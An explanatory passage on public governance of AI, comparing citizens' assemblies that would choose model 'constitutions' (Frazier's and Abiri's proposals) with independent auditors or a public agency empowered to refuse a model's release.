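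A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to hear from experts and asks them for a recommendation. Ireland's assembly on abortion recommended changing the constitution, and the government then held a referendum, which passed in 2018. Assemblies on AI have had less influence. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for an experimental model, and in 2024 Belgium asked 60 residents for their views on AI, but neither group had the power to stop anything.

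Frazier would use federal contracts to give an assembly some power over how AI models behave. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and developers would have to train a model on one of them to win certain contracts. AI companies, research groups, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions. A developer could refuse and give up the contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so.

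Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, offers a stronger proposal as a thought experiment. The public would help draft the constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and every frontier model in the country, including those private companies sell, would have to follow it.

Either plan would give ordinary people more influence than they have over a constitution that a company writes for itself. But Frazier's council would choose among drafts written by others, and industry experts would help prepare its training materials, so companies could influence both the options and how the council judges them. Both plans focus mainly on how a model behaves and don't settle who decides whether to release it. Host communities had the same complaint about mining companies that would discuss truck routes but not whether to build the mine.

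An auditor with the power to refuse could decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, even if the company's own scientists think it is safe. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power. Who pays the auditor also matters. Vale hired the company that certified its dam at Brumadinho, and an AI developer could also look for an auditor who was likely to approve its model. A public agency, or an auditor that the agency assigns and the whole industry pays for, would have less to lose by refusing.

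Even an incorruptible auditor can't consent to a risk on the public's behalf. An engineer may be able to estimate whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million a year, but has no special authority to decide that this risk is acceptable. A legislature could set the limit, perhaps after asking a citizens' assembly, and an agency could then refuse any release that exceeded it. The agency could reverse an approval later if the model stayed on the developer's computers, but it couldn't undo the release of published weights.
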